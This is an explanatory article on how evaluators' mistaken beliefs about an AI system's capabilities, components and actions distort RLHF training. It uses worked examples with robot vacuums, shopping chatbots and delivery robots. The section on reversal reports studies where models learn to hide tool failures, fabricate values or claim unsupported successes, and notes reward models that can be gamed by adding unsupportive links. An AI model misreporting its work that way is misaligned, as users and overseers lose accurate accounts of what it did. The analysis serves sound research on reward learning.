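# Feedback distorted by humans' mistaken beliefs about what the AI controls

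## How AI systems learn from human judgments

Developers train many AI systems on human judgments of what those systems do. An evaluator, who may be a paid labeller, a robot's teacher or an ordinary user, watches a robot or reads a chatbot's answer. The evaluator then gives feedback by rating it, picking the better of two attempts, correcting a mistake or switching the system off. A learning algorithm adjusts the system so that its later behaviour would earn better feedback. Feedback depends on what the evaluator wants and on what the evaluator believes about the system, and those beliefs can be wrong.

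In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) describe a robot vacuum cleaner that works on most floors but may get stuck on hardwood, which is too slippery for it to grip. The living room has a hardwood floor, so the robot rightly skips that room and cleans the rest of the house. The owner doesn't know about the hardwood problem and gives a low rating, but would have given a high one had they known. A mistaken belief can also raise the rating. If the robot gets stuck in the living room and slowly cleans the floor there, an owner who thinks it is designed to clean one room at a time may rate it highly.

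Suppose the owner values a clean room at 1 point and a stuck robot at −3, and the robot gets stuck nine times in ten when it drives onto hardwood. Driving in is then worth 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 points on average, and staying out is worth 0. The owner, however, believes that driving in always produces a clean room, worth 1 point, and so gives the robot a low rating for staying out. The learning algorithm has the true odds of getting stuck but no record of the owner's belief. If it takes the rating at face value, it will infer that driving in is worth more than 0 to the owner. That would be true only if the owner hardly minded a stuck robot, valuing it above about −0.11 points, or valued a clean living room at more than 27 points. Neither is true of this owner, but a robot that learns either set of values will drive onto the hardwood.

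Gong and Zhang produced this kind of reversal in a simulation on a grid of 49 squares, where the simulated evaluator mistook the robot's "up" command for "down" and vice versa. Two learning methods that assumed the evaluator was correct inferred rewards that pointed the opposite way from the true ones. A method that also estimated the evaluator's beliefs came much closer to the true rewards. The ratings came from a formula, so the experiment tested how algorithms respond to such feedback and did not measure how often real people give it.

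### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. A *situation* (researchers usually write "state") is everything relevant about the present moment, including where the vacuum is, which rooms are still dirty and how full the battery is. An *action* is something the system can do in a situation, such as driving forward or turning back at the living-room door. The *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each situation. For example, a vacuum's policy might include "turn back at hardwood".

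The *dynamics* describe what happens when the system takes an action in a given situation, usually as a set of probabilities. For example, driving forward nearly always moves the vacuum forward on carpet but mostly doesn't on hardwood. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat to distinguish the dynamics from the policy. The thermostat can switch the heater on, but it doesn't control how fast the room then warms up.

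*Reward* is a number measuring how desirable an action or its outcome is, like the 1 and the −3 above. *Return* is the total reward over a run, often with later rewards counting somewhat less. The *value* of a situation is the expected return from that point on under a given policy. If only the living room is left to clean, the value of standing at its door is 0 for a vacuum that always turns back and −2.6 for one that always drives in.

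The *advantage* of an action compares it with what the policy would have achieved anyway. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, write it as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of situation s and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a there and following the policy afterwards. Measured against the best policy, turning back at the door has an advantage of 0 and driving in has one of −2.6. The result changes under the owner's *mental model*, meaning the owner's beliefs about how the vacuum works, what it can do and what causes its results. In that model the floor holds no danger, so driving in has an advantage of 0 and turning back has one of −1. The rewards are the same in both calculations, so the difference in dynamics alone reverses which action ranks higher.

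*Credit assignment* means finding out which action or part deserves the praise or blame for a result. An owner who comes home at five to a stuck robot vacuum sees its wheels spinning, but it got stuck because it crossed the threshold at two.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In textbook problems, a programmer writes the reward function, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. The researchers instead learned the reward from human judgments, a method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip in each pair. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which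 took less than an hour to collect.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a general-purpose language model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started with a model already trained to imitate answers written by people, then followed three steps.

First, about 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairwise comparisons, so a ranking of nine responses gives 36.

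Next they fitted a *reward model*, a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number predicting how evaluators would judge it. The link between the numbers and the choices is the logistic choice formula, also known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses. If they are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 points gives it 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. To fit the reward model, an optimiser adjusts it until the formula gives the evaluators' actual choices the highest possible probability. If 88 of 100 owners prefer the clip of the vacuum heading into the living room over the clip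 of it turning away, the fitted reward for heading in is about 2 points higher.

Finally, they trained the policy against the reward model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the exact solution to this trade-off. The ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Errors in the reward therefore affect a response's odds exponentially. If β is 0.5, one point of reward given in error multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by about 7.4.

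RLHF spread because it worked well. Ouyang and colleagues found that evaluators preferred the responses of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Lambert describes RLHF as of 2026 as one part of a longer training sequence that also includes imitation of chosen examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It remains the main tool for training qualities that only human judgment can assess.

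The choice formula has no term for the evaluator's beliefs. It contains the two rewards and, implicitly, some randomness, because Zeng and colleagues derive it by supposing that the evaluator perceives each option's reward plus a random disturbance and picks the larger sum. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang point out that standard methods assume the evaluator and the learning algorithm work from the same dynamics. When they don't, the method attributes the difference to the reward, so users who avoid a safe shortcut because they think it dangerous will seem to like long routes. In their randomised trial with 211 participants, being told that the ground was slippery rather than stable changed the feedback people gave on planned routes, although the goal stayed the same.

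Dandekar and colleagues point out that standard RLHF also treats a preference as a response only to what happened in the clip, not to what could have happened or what might come next. Christiano and colleagues seem to have tried hard to make this true. They told contractors to judge only what they saw and to ignore how the game had reached that point, and they had them play each Atari game for five minutes first. Five minutes is probably enough to learn what the paddle does in Pong, but it is harder to think of equivalent practice for judging a system that searches the web and runs its own code.

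Mistaken beliefs about what the AI controls can also distort feedback on chatbots. Lambert explains that RLHF for language models usually has no dynamics, since the entire response to a prompt counts as one action and ends the episode. But evaluators still have beliefs about what a better response could have contained and how the system arrived at the one it gave. Zeng and colleagues note a similar limitation in the related model for learning from demonstrations, which assumes complete information about the available choices. The vacuum's owner doesn't meet that condition either, because a reliably clean living room was never among the choices. RLHF for language models does involve dynamics when the model uses tools over many steps.

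### Four kinds of mistaken belief

The vacuum's owner has a mistaken capability belief, that is, a mistaken belief about how well the system will act and what its actions can achieve. The owner overestimates the machine and so punishes caution. Overestimation can also lead people to reward recklessness. In an example from Dandekar and colleagues, a labeller prefers the quick road along a cliff edge because they believe a self-driving car will steer it perfectly.

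People can also be wrong about which component was responsible. A component is a separable part of a deployed system, such as the language model, a search tool or a second agent. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot for the price of a kettle. The search tool fetches last year's page, and the language model accurately reports the price on it. The customer is charged more at the till and gives the chat a thumbs-down. If the developer trains the language model on that rating, the model is penalised for the search tool's mistake. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, observed something close to this in a naval strategy game, where 26 participants took advice from one AI on attack and another on defence. After bad results, participants tended to blame one of the two advisers and often failed to identify the decisions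 that had caused them. Parakh and Feigh liken this to the credit assignment problem in reinforcement learning. The study was small, and neither adviser learned from the blame, so it is evidence of how people assign blame but not of how that blame affects training.

People can also be mistaken about what the AI did. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to summarise a forty-page lease. She rates the fluent summary highly because she assumes it covers the whole document, but the assistant processed only the first ten pages. Christiano and colleagues had a milder visibility problem. The usual reward functions for their simulated robots penalise large motor forces, but nobody can see those forces in a video clip, so the researchers removed the penalty.

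The remaining kind of mistaken belief is about how the AI learns from feedback. For example, someone likes a chatbot's recipe but not the joke at the end, and clicks thumbs-down to get rid of the joke. RLHF normally attaches the reward to the whole response, so the click penalizes the recipe too. This user knows what the system did and is mistaken only about the effect of the click.

### Carelessness, values and taste

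Plenty of feedback is poor for other reasons. As a rough test, feedback reflects a mistaken belief if accurate information would change it without changing what the evaluator wants, as it clearly would for the vacuum's owner.

Carelessness differs from mistaken belief because someone who clicks the wrong button may already have all the facts. Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness by assuming a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, which means that even a vastly better clip wins only 95% of the time. Such random errors go in both directions, whereas an owner who is mistaken about what a robot vacuum controls errs in the same direction every time it skips the living room. Gong and Zhang call ratings of this second kind "biased (not just noisy)". *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that an evaluator's own condition might also push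 ratings in a consistent direction, though the size of any such effect is unknown. The paper also describes a limitation in how developers check reward models, which applies equally to mistaken beliefs. Developers usually test how well a reward model predicts human judgments kept out of its training, and if those judgments come from people with the same bias, the test will not reveal it. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. A misconception shared by both groups would not have lowered either figure.

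People with accurate information can still disagree about values. Two owners may both know about the hardwood but differ over whether a spotless kitchen is worth an hour of noise. The contractors who worked for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the researchers explicitly say that the resulting model reflects the preferences of a particular group of people. Some of the disagreement was presumably about values, but the agreement rate doesn't distinguish this from disagreement caused by carelessness or unequal knowledge of the system.

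A taste for long or flattering answers is the hardest of these to distinguish from a mistaken belief. Lambert attributes the wordiness of RLHF-trained models partly to evaluators who read quickly and find longer answers more thorough or more trustworthy. If a reader simply enjoys detail, explaining how the system works will not change her preference. Another reader may choose the same answer because she takes its length as a sign that the system checked more sources, which is a false belief about what the AI did.

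## When a mistaken belief adds noise and when it teaches the wrong behaviour

The harm a mistaken belief does in training depends on which behaviours it leads the evaluator to misjudge. An evaluator who unfairly marks down every behaviour by the same amount does little lasting harm, though training may take longer. If the evaluator unfairly marks down mostly the best behaviour, the system may learn to avoid it. A belief can also make the evaluator overlook one of the system's choices, so the feedback gives no guidance on that choice.

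We can write the feedback as F(s, a, w, b), where s is the situation, a is the AI's action, w stands for factors outside the AI's control, and b is the evaluator's belief about the system. In the kettle example, s is the customer's question, a is the chatbot's decision to search the shop's website, and w is whether the search tool is working. The belief b might be the customer's assumption that the tool never fails.

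### How training uses the feedback

RLHF mostly relies on policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy's parameters a little after each batch of feedback. If π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, they move the parameters in this direction:

average of F(s, a, w, b) × ∇ log π(a|s)

The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that makes action a more likely. The algorithm steps in that direction after positive feedback, further if the feedback is higher, and in the opposite direction after negative feedback. It receives F as a single number, so it can't separate the effects of the action, the outage and the belief.

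Any part of F that depends only on the situation averages to zero. Suppose an evaluator likes questions about kettles and adds c(s) points to every answer to one. Since ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π, the bonus contributes

Σ π(a|s) × c(s) × ∇ log π(a|s) = c(s) × Σ ∇π(a|s) = c(s) × ∇ Σ π(a|s) = c(s) × ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all possible actions. The probabilities always add up to one, so an equal push on all of them moves none of them. Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, prove that the same holds for anything that depends only on s and w, as long as the action doesn't influence w. If every answer loses a point during an outage, whatever the AI did, those lost points cancel out too.

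On average, only differences in feedback between actions affect which action the AI learns to favour. For a choice between two actions, the average push towards the first is p(1 − p) times the first action's average feedback minus the second's, where p is the first action's current probability. A mistaken belief can shrink that difference, eliminate it or reverse its sign.

### Noise

Suppose the search tool works half the time, whatever the AI does. When it works, an AI that reads the results carefully succeeds 80% of the time and a careless one 60%. When it is down, both fail. An evaluator who knows about the outages sets those runs aside and compares 80% with 60%. An evaluator who holds the AI responsible for every result compares 40% with 30%. Careful reading still scores higher, so the AI still learns it, but the difference is harder to detect.

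A success-or-failure label with success rate p has variance p(1 − p). The number of labels it takes to tell two success rates apart is proportional to the sum of their variances divided by the square of the gap:

Informed evaluator: (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.20² = 10

Mistaken evaluator: (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.10² = 45

The mistaken evaluator therefore has to supply 4.5 times as many labels. The gap reaches twice its standard error after 180 labels per behaviour instead of 40. The difference in runs is smaller, because the informed evaluator discards half of them and so needs 80 runs to get 40 labels.

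Rarer outages require far fewer extra labels. If the tool fails 10% of the time, the same calculation gives about 1.4 times as many labels. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports a result that fits this. The researchers injected random tool errors while training an agent, then tested it without errors. Its success rate barely changed at low error rates, though a 10% rate caused noticeable difficulty. Agents that make many calls are more likely to encounter a failure. If each call has a 10% chance of failing, ten calls have a 65% chance of at least one failure.

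Developers can remove some of this noise if they have a record of w. Mao and colleagues trained an agent to send computing jobs to one of two servers, where a burst of large jobs could make a good decision look bad. They subtracted the expected result, given the jobs that actually arrived, from each actual result. This left the average gradient unchanged, cut its variance by a factor of 50 and raised the agent's test reward by 33%. A developer with a log of search outages could do the same for the chatbot. The expected score during an outage is 0, so those runs would add nothing to the gradient, and the mistaken evaluator's remaining labels would be as useful as the informed evaluator's.

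### Reversal

Now suppose the AI can either search for an answer or guess from memory. Right answers score +1 and wrong ones −1. If the search fails, the AI says so, and an informed evaluator scores that honest report 0. The search works half the time, and when it does, the AI's answer is right 90% of the time. A guess is right 50% of the time.

Searching, informed evaluator: 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.40

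Searching, evaluator who blames the AI for outages: 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.10

Guessing, either evaluator: 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

Both evaluators value right answers equally, but the one who blames the AI for outages teaches it to guess instead of searching. Outages lower the AI's score only when it searches, so they no longer cancel out.

Blaming the AI for outages teaches it to guess instead of search only if the penalty outweighs the advantage of searching. An evaluator who took off half a point for an outage would still score searching at 0.15. With a full-point penalty, searching stays ahead if outages affect fewer than 44% of searches, or if more than one evaluator in five knows about them. These margins depend on guesses being right only 50% of the time. If the AI's memory were right 85% of the time, guessing would be worth 0.70, and a 6% outage rate would be enough to reverse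 the order. An informed evaluator would score searching at 0.75, but one who blames the AI would score it at 0.69.

The AI might also search first and, if the search fails, guess without mentioning the failure. The blaming evaluator's scores for this average 0.40, against −0.10 for searching and reporting honestly, so the AI could keep searching but learn to hide outages. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a general rule for when to admit ignorance. If right answers score 1, admissions 0 and wrong answers −λ, an AI should answer only when its confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1. If the evaluator also scores admissions −1, the threshold drops to zero, and any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

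Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained language models under both kinds of scoring, with "I don't know" scored either 0 or −1, the same as a wrong answer. With the −1 penalty, the models almost stopped admitting ignorance. On one question-answering test with retrieved documents, a Llama model trained this way answered 60.3% of questions correctly and 39.5% incorrectly. The same model trained with the 0 score answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% incorrectly, and declined the rest. An automatic procedure assigned the scores, so the experiment supports the claim that penalizing admissions of ignorance teaches guessing, but it doesn't show how often human evaluators penalize them.

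Current models report some tool failures honestly and hide others. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash unusable tool results. Under a typical deployment prompt, it always reported the problem honestly when the tool returned an explicit error. When the tool reported success but returned a redacted value, 45.3% of responses either asserted an unsupported value or gave a false reason for declining. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Nemotron Super 3 claimed unsupported successes in 25% to 34% of responses after visible tool failures. Most of these claims came from tasks that forced a choice or asked the model to conceal the failure, and the rate was near zero with neutral prompts. Neither study traced the behaviour to training, so feedback that blames models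 for outages is only one possible cause.

Automated scoring can also count failures outside a model's control against it. *iCoder-27B* (2026) reports that compiler crashes, timeouts and hardware faults sometimes prevented any verdict on a coding model's attempts during training, and that "Infrastructure failure was being learned as policy failure". The developers retried attempts after listed kinds of system failure and left out those they still couldn't judge.

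### Missing credit

Suppose the chatbot can choose whether to open its answer with the date of the web page it used. The customer would find the date useful because it might show that the price is old, but she thinks the shop's template controls that line, so she ignores it and rates the rest of the answer. Her average rating is the same with or without the date, so the AI gets no guidance on whether to include it.

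The AI will then tend to keep its existing habit, especially as RLHF penalises drifting far from the starting model. The habit can still change by accident. For example, if careful answers include dates more often, rewarding care may also teach the AI to include more dates. Missing credit is probably harder to notice than a reversal, because it produces no bad ratings for a developer to investigate.

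Wei and colleagues describe a related limitation of an algorithm that compares several responses to the same question. If one response admits ignorance and another makes something up, and both score −1, the algorithm does not favour either one.

### Whether more feedback helps

More labels would eventually overcome the noise in the careful-reading example, but in the reversal example they would only make the AI more likely to guess, and in the date example they would have no effect. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) expresses this difference as a single number, J, the chance that good behaviour earns a positive score minus the chance that bad behaviour does. In the paper's model of training, bad behaviour dies out if J is above zero, takes over if J is below zero, and does not change systematically if J is zero.

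For careful and careless reading, J is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 with the informed evaluator and 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 with the mistaken one, so the AI still learns to read carefully from the mistaken evaluator, but more slowly. When the evaluator blames the AI for outages, searching earns a positive score 45% of the time and guessing 50%, so J is −0.05 and training favours guessing. Rad and colleagues tested this prediction by using deliberately corrupted scores to train a small language model to write Python programs. The model's accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

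The theory may understate the harm from noise. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that earlier evidence of robustness to noise came partly from "wrong" answer keys that were right. They also corrected a set of 600 examples of questions paired with database queries, 62% of which contained errors. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5% to 12% less accurate. An answer key that is wrong for a particular question rewards the same wrong answer every time, which is a reversal for that question even if J is positive on average. Similarly, an evaluator with a mistaken belief about a system could judge most answers fairly but consistently misjudge the ones that depend on search.

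### When a reward model stands in between

So far, the evaluator's scores have gone straight into the policy-gradient formula. In RLHF they usually pass through a reward model first. Its input is the prompt and the response, with no record of the outage or the evaluator's belief. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such information "hidden context" because it affects people's judgments but isn't an input to the reward model.

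Since the reward model's input doesn't show the outage, the model learns to penalise whatever features of the answer tend to accompany outages. The most obvious is the sentence admitting that the search failed, but it might also penalise an apology or a lack of links. Answers where nothing went wrong can then lose points too. For example, "The shop's website doesn't list a price" resembles an outage report, so it may score badly even if the search worked.

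This can turn noise into a reversal. In the careful-reading example, outages lowered the scores of both behaviours equally, so the effect cancelled out. But if the reward model learns to mark down answers without links, the penalty depends on something the AI controls, and the AI can raise its score by adding links whether or not they support the answer.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that a reward model can fail badly when its input omits a relevant factor. They trained a simulated robot to feed a person with a spoon, using preferences computed from the true reward. The robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's input included everything relevant, and 4% of the time when it left out the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon close to the person's mouth but spilled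 the food on the way. A robot trained directly on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same information missing from its input, so the omission had harmed the reward model rather than the robot's ability to do the task. The preferences in this experiment were accurate. A mistaken evaluator creates the opposite problem, because the hidden factor affects the judgments when it shouldn't.

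The effect of a mistaken belief also depends on whether evaluators give ratings or comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a model fitted to numerical ratings by least squares learns the average rating across the hidden context, while a model fitted to pairwise comparisons ranks options by how often they win. Suppose evaluators judge the habits of searching first and guessing from memory directly. Informed evaluators rate searching 0.40 points higher, and those who blame the AI for outages rate guessing 0.10 points higher. Searching has the higher average rating until 80% of evaluators are mistaken, but guessing wins most comparisons once more than half are.

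### Separating skill from luck

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a reward that depends partly on luck. Alice plays football with strangers. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and scores the winning goal. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm makes everything Alice did more likely. But by the end of the game, Alice has learned how good Megan is. She can compare the win with the expected result for a team that includes Megan, which is close to +1, and give her own play almost no credit.

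The method of Mesnard and colleagues learns to extract this kind of hindsight information from the record of a run. The information must not reveal which action the AI took, because the AI can then attribute the whole result to luck and stop learning, which the researchers compare to learned helplessness. In one test, an agent had to collect a key that would later open a door for 1 point, and in between it could pick up ten apples, each randomly worth either 1 or 10 points. A standard algorithm needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, while the new method learned the task quickly. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a later method, which outperformed the other methods in a noisy task but did slightly worse than some of them when there was no noise.

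These methods would help with the noise in the careful-reading example, but they can't fix a reversal. Mesnard and colleagues designed their method to leave the average gradient unchanged, which is desirable when the rewards are right. If evaluators blame the AI for outages, a developer can subtract the expected score during an outage from every score given during one, but searching will still average 0.10 points less than guessing. The AI would learn the wrong behaviour, guessing, from fewer examples. For searching to average more than guessing, the evaluators would have to give different scores, which they might do if someone told them about the outages.

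### Results outside a worker's control

Events the AI doesn't control can still help evaluators judge what it did. Accountants have a rule for pay, the controllability principle, that people should be judged only on what they control, and economists have found that it needs careful interpretation. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) considers a repairman whose effort affects how long a machine runs. The machine can also break down because a component outside his control fails. An owner who finds out which component failed can write a better contract than one who knows only when the machine stopped. Holmström proves what economists call the informativeness principle: an additional signal can improve a contract if and only if it carries information about the worker's effort beyond what the result already reveals.

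In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström uses the principle to explain why comparing workers with their colleagues can make sense. A worker doesn't control colleagues' results, but those results may reveal conditions that affected everyone. Similarly, if every assistant that used a search tool failed in the same hour, an evaluator has good reason to suspect an outage. A wrong answer is then weaker evidence of carelessness than if the tool had worked. What the AI did after the outage, such as trying again, may also be informative.

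The comparison with pay is imperfect. In Holmström's basic model, the employer and the worker agree on the probabilities of outside events, so the employer doesn't have the kind of mistaken belief that causes a reversal. Noise is costly in that model because workers dislike risk and must be paid to bear it, whereas in AI training it mainly means that more labels are needed. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb also argue that the benefit of measuring performance more precisely can shrink towards zero, which might justify leaving some luck in people's pay.

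Removing luck from rewards can also distort decisions. Holmström warns against fully adjusting oil executives' pay for the oil price, because doing so would distort their investment decisions. Similarly, if training discards every run with an outage, an AI that can choose between tools gains nothing by choosing the more reliable one. The AI may also cause the failure, for example by writing a program that never stops. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes a training system that counts such failures against the AI but discards crashes caused by the server. The researchers say they know of no exact way to tell the two apart when an agent runs its own code on the same machine.

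## Mistaken beliefs about what the AI can do

An evaluator's belief about what the AI can do matters most when they have to judge a decision before seeing how it turns out. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a house with steps up to the front door and a long ramp round the side. Climbing the steps without falling saves time and is worth +1 to the evaluator, a fall that breaks the parcel is worth −1, and taking the ramp is worth 0. The robot falls only when it controls its legs badly. The evaluator compares two short clips, one ending with the robot's foot on the first step and the other ending as it turns towards the ramp.

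An evaluator who expects the robot to climb cleanly 80% of the time values the steps at 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 and prefers them to the ramp. If the robot actually climbs cleanly 40% of the time, the steps are worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2, and the ramp is better.

The ranking changes at a success rate of 50%, so some large errors do no harm. Someone who expects 95% from a robot that manages 60% greatly overestimates it but still correctly prefers the steps. Underestimation can do just as much harm as overestimation. Someone who expects 30% from a robot that manages 90% will teach it to take the ramp, which loses 0.8 points each time.

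### Three ways to model the evaluator's choice

To learn from the evaluator's choice, an algorithm needs a formula for how the evaluator made it. Researchers have proposed several that give each clip a score and put the difference between the two scores into the logistic choice formula. Three of them differ only in the score, which they add up over the steps of the clip:

Partial return: Σ r(s, a)

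Regret: −Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

Belief-based: Σ [Q^π̂(s, a) − V^π̂(s)]

*Partial return* is the total reward inside the clip. Christiano and colleagues used this score, which does not account for beliefs about what happens after the clip ends. In both clips, the robot has neither delivered nor dropped the parcel by the end, so both score 0 and the formula predicts that people will choose each clip equally often.

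Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people don't judge clips by partial return. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. Partial return is higher for the first clip because the scrape lowers the reward and the crash hasn't happened yet. Most people would presumably prefer the second.

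Knox and colleagues propose scoring clips by *regret*, how much worse each action is than the best one available. The stars in the formula mean that the values assume the best possible policy from then on, so an evaluator who judges by regret expects perfect behaviour after the clip. A perfect robot never falls, so the steps are worth 1 and choosing the ramp has a regret of 1.

The regret formula also assumes that evaluators can recognise the best action, which Knox and colleagues say will be less true where people lack expertise. Christiano and colleagues' contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and typically answered in three to five seconds. They probably had time to spot a bad move but not to work out the best one.

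The *belief-based* formula of Dandekar and colleagues replaces the best possible policy with π̂, the policy the evaluator imagines the AI following. The score is the sum of the advantages under that policy. Regret is the special case in which the evaluator imagines a perfect AI. (A related formula, the bootstrapped return, adds the value the evaluator expects after the clip to the rewards inside it.)

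The formulas make different predictions about the robot clips:

| Formula | What the evaluator expects after the clip | Value of steps minus ramp | Predicted share choosing the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Not considered | 0 | 50% |
| Regret | A perfect climb | 1 | 73% |
| Belief-based, mistaken evaluator | 80% chance of a clean climb | 0.6 | 65% |
| Belief-based, accurate evaluator | 40% chance of a clean climb | −0.2 | 45% |

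An algorithm that uses the wrong formula can infer the wrong rewards from accurate records of people's choices. Suppose 65% of evaluators choose the steps because they expect an 80% success rate, but the algorithm assumes they are judging by partial return. It will infer that putting a foot on the first step is in itself worth 0.6 points more than turning towards the ramp. It may learn the correct rewards for a clean climb and a fall from other clips, and these average −0.2 for this robot. The total for the steps is then 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the robot climbs. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this kind of error when evaluators judge by regret and the algorithm treats their opinion of a decision as a reward for the outcome.

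### Judging decisions and judging outcomes

Asking evaluators to judge only outcomes would make them rely less on their beliefs about what the AI can do, but it can also remove information. Knox and colleagues show this with a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that wins a prize half the time and loses 10 points otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.5 points on average if the prize is 11 points, and −0.5 if the prize is 9. In both cases, an evaluator who judges outcomes without random error will rank winning first, the safe option second and losing last, so the algorithm cannot learn from these rankings whether to gamble, no matter how many it receives.

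An evaluator who judges decisions prefers the gamble when the prize is 11 points, even in a clip where it loses, and the safe option when the prize is 9 points, even over a clip where the gamble wins. The algorithm can learn what to do from these answers, but they are only as good as the evaluator's estimate of the odds.

Random error in evaluators' choices partly fixes the problem with outcome judgments. If evaluators choose a big win over the safe option more often than they choose a small win over it, we can use the percentages to infer how much the outcomes are worth. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, even without random error.

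Knox and colleagues also tested the partial-return and regret formulas on people. Participants learned a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 in the game, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. They practised driving the van and then compared pairs of short drives. After excluding people who didn't seem to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

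Regret predicted these preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made. The improvement is modest, but there is more direct evidence that people looked beyond the rewards in the clip. Even when the difference in partial return between two drives was held constant, people tended to favour the drive that had improved the van's position more.

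With small sets of preferences, the regret-based method also found a near-optimal policy more often than the method based on partial return. With large sets, both methods did well.

Participants in this experiment had little room to be mistaken about what the van could do, because it always moved as directed and they had driven it themselves. The result supports including the future in a model of people's judgments, but it doesn't show whether people imagine a perfect driver or a fallible one.

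### Which belief would be best

An evaluator could imagine the robot as it is today, as it will be after training, or as a perfect machine. Dandekar and colleagues argue that the evaluator should ideally imagine the best policy that training can reach.

The robot will have to climb the steps with its own skill. Suppose its camera detects the edges of the steps poorly, so the robot climbs cleanly only 40% of the time even after thorough training. An evaluator who imagines a perfect climber will value the steps at 1 and recommend them. That is good advice for a robot with a better camera, but this one would do better on the ramp.

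Evaluators can also go wrong by judging the robot on its current ability. Suppose it climbs the steps cleanly 40% of the time now but could reach 90% with training. At 90%, the steps are worth 0.8, yet an evaluator who goes by the robot's current performance will prefer the ramp. Developers can collect new feedback as the robot improves, but a robot that has learned to take the ramp gets little practice at climbing.

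The ideal belief is hard to form because evaluators usually give feedback before anyone knows how good the system will become. A sensible preference for the ramp could also become a mistake if a developer reuses it to train a more capable robot. Dandekar and colleagues advise developers to tell labellers about the agent's capabilities, but to help labellers form the ideal belief, developers would have to forecast those capabilities themselves.

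### How much a mistaken belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the harm from a mistaken capability belief:

loss in return ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

Here δ is the size of the belief error, which we can measure as the largest gap, across all situations and actions, between the advantage the evaluator perceives and the advantage under the ideal belief. The discount factor γ is the fraction of its value a reward keeps for each step it is delayed. If γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 10 times δ, and if γ is 0.99, it is at most 100 times δ.

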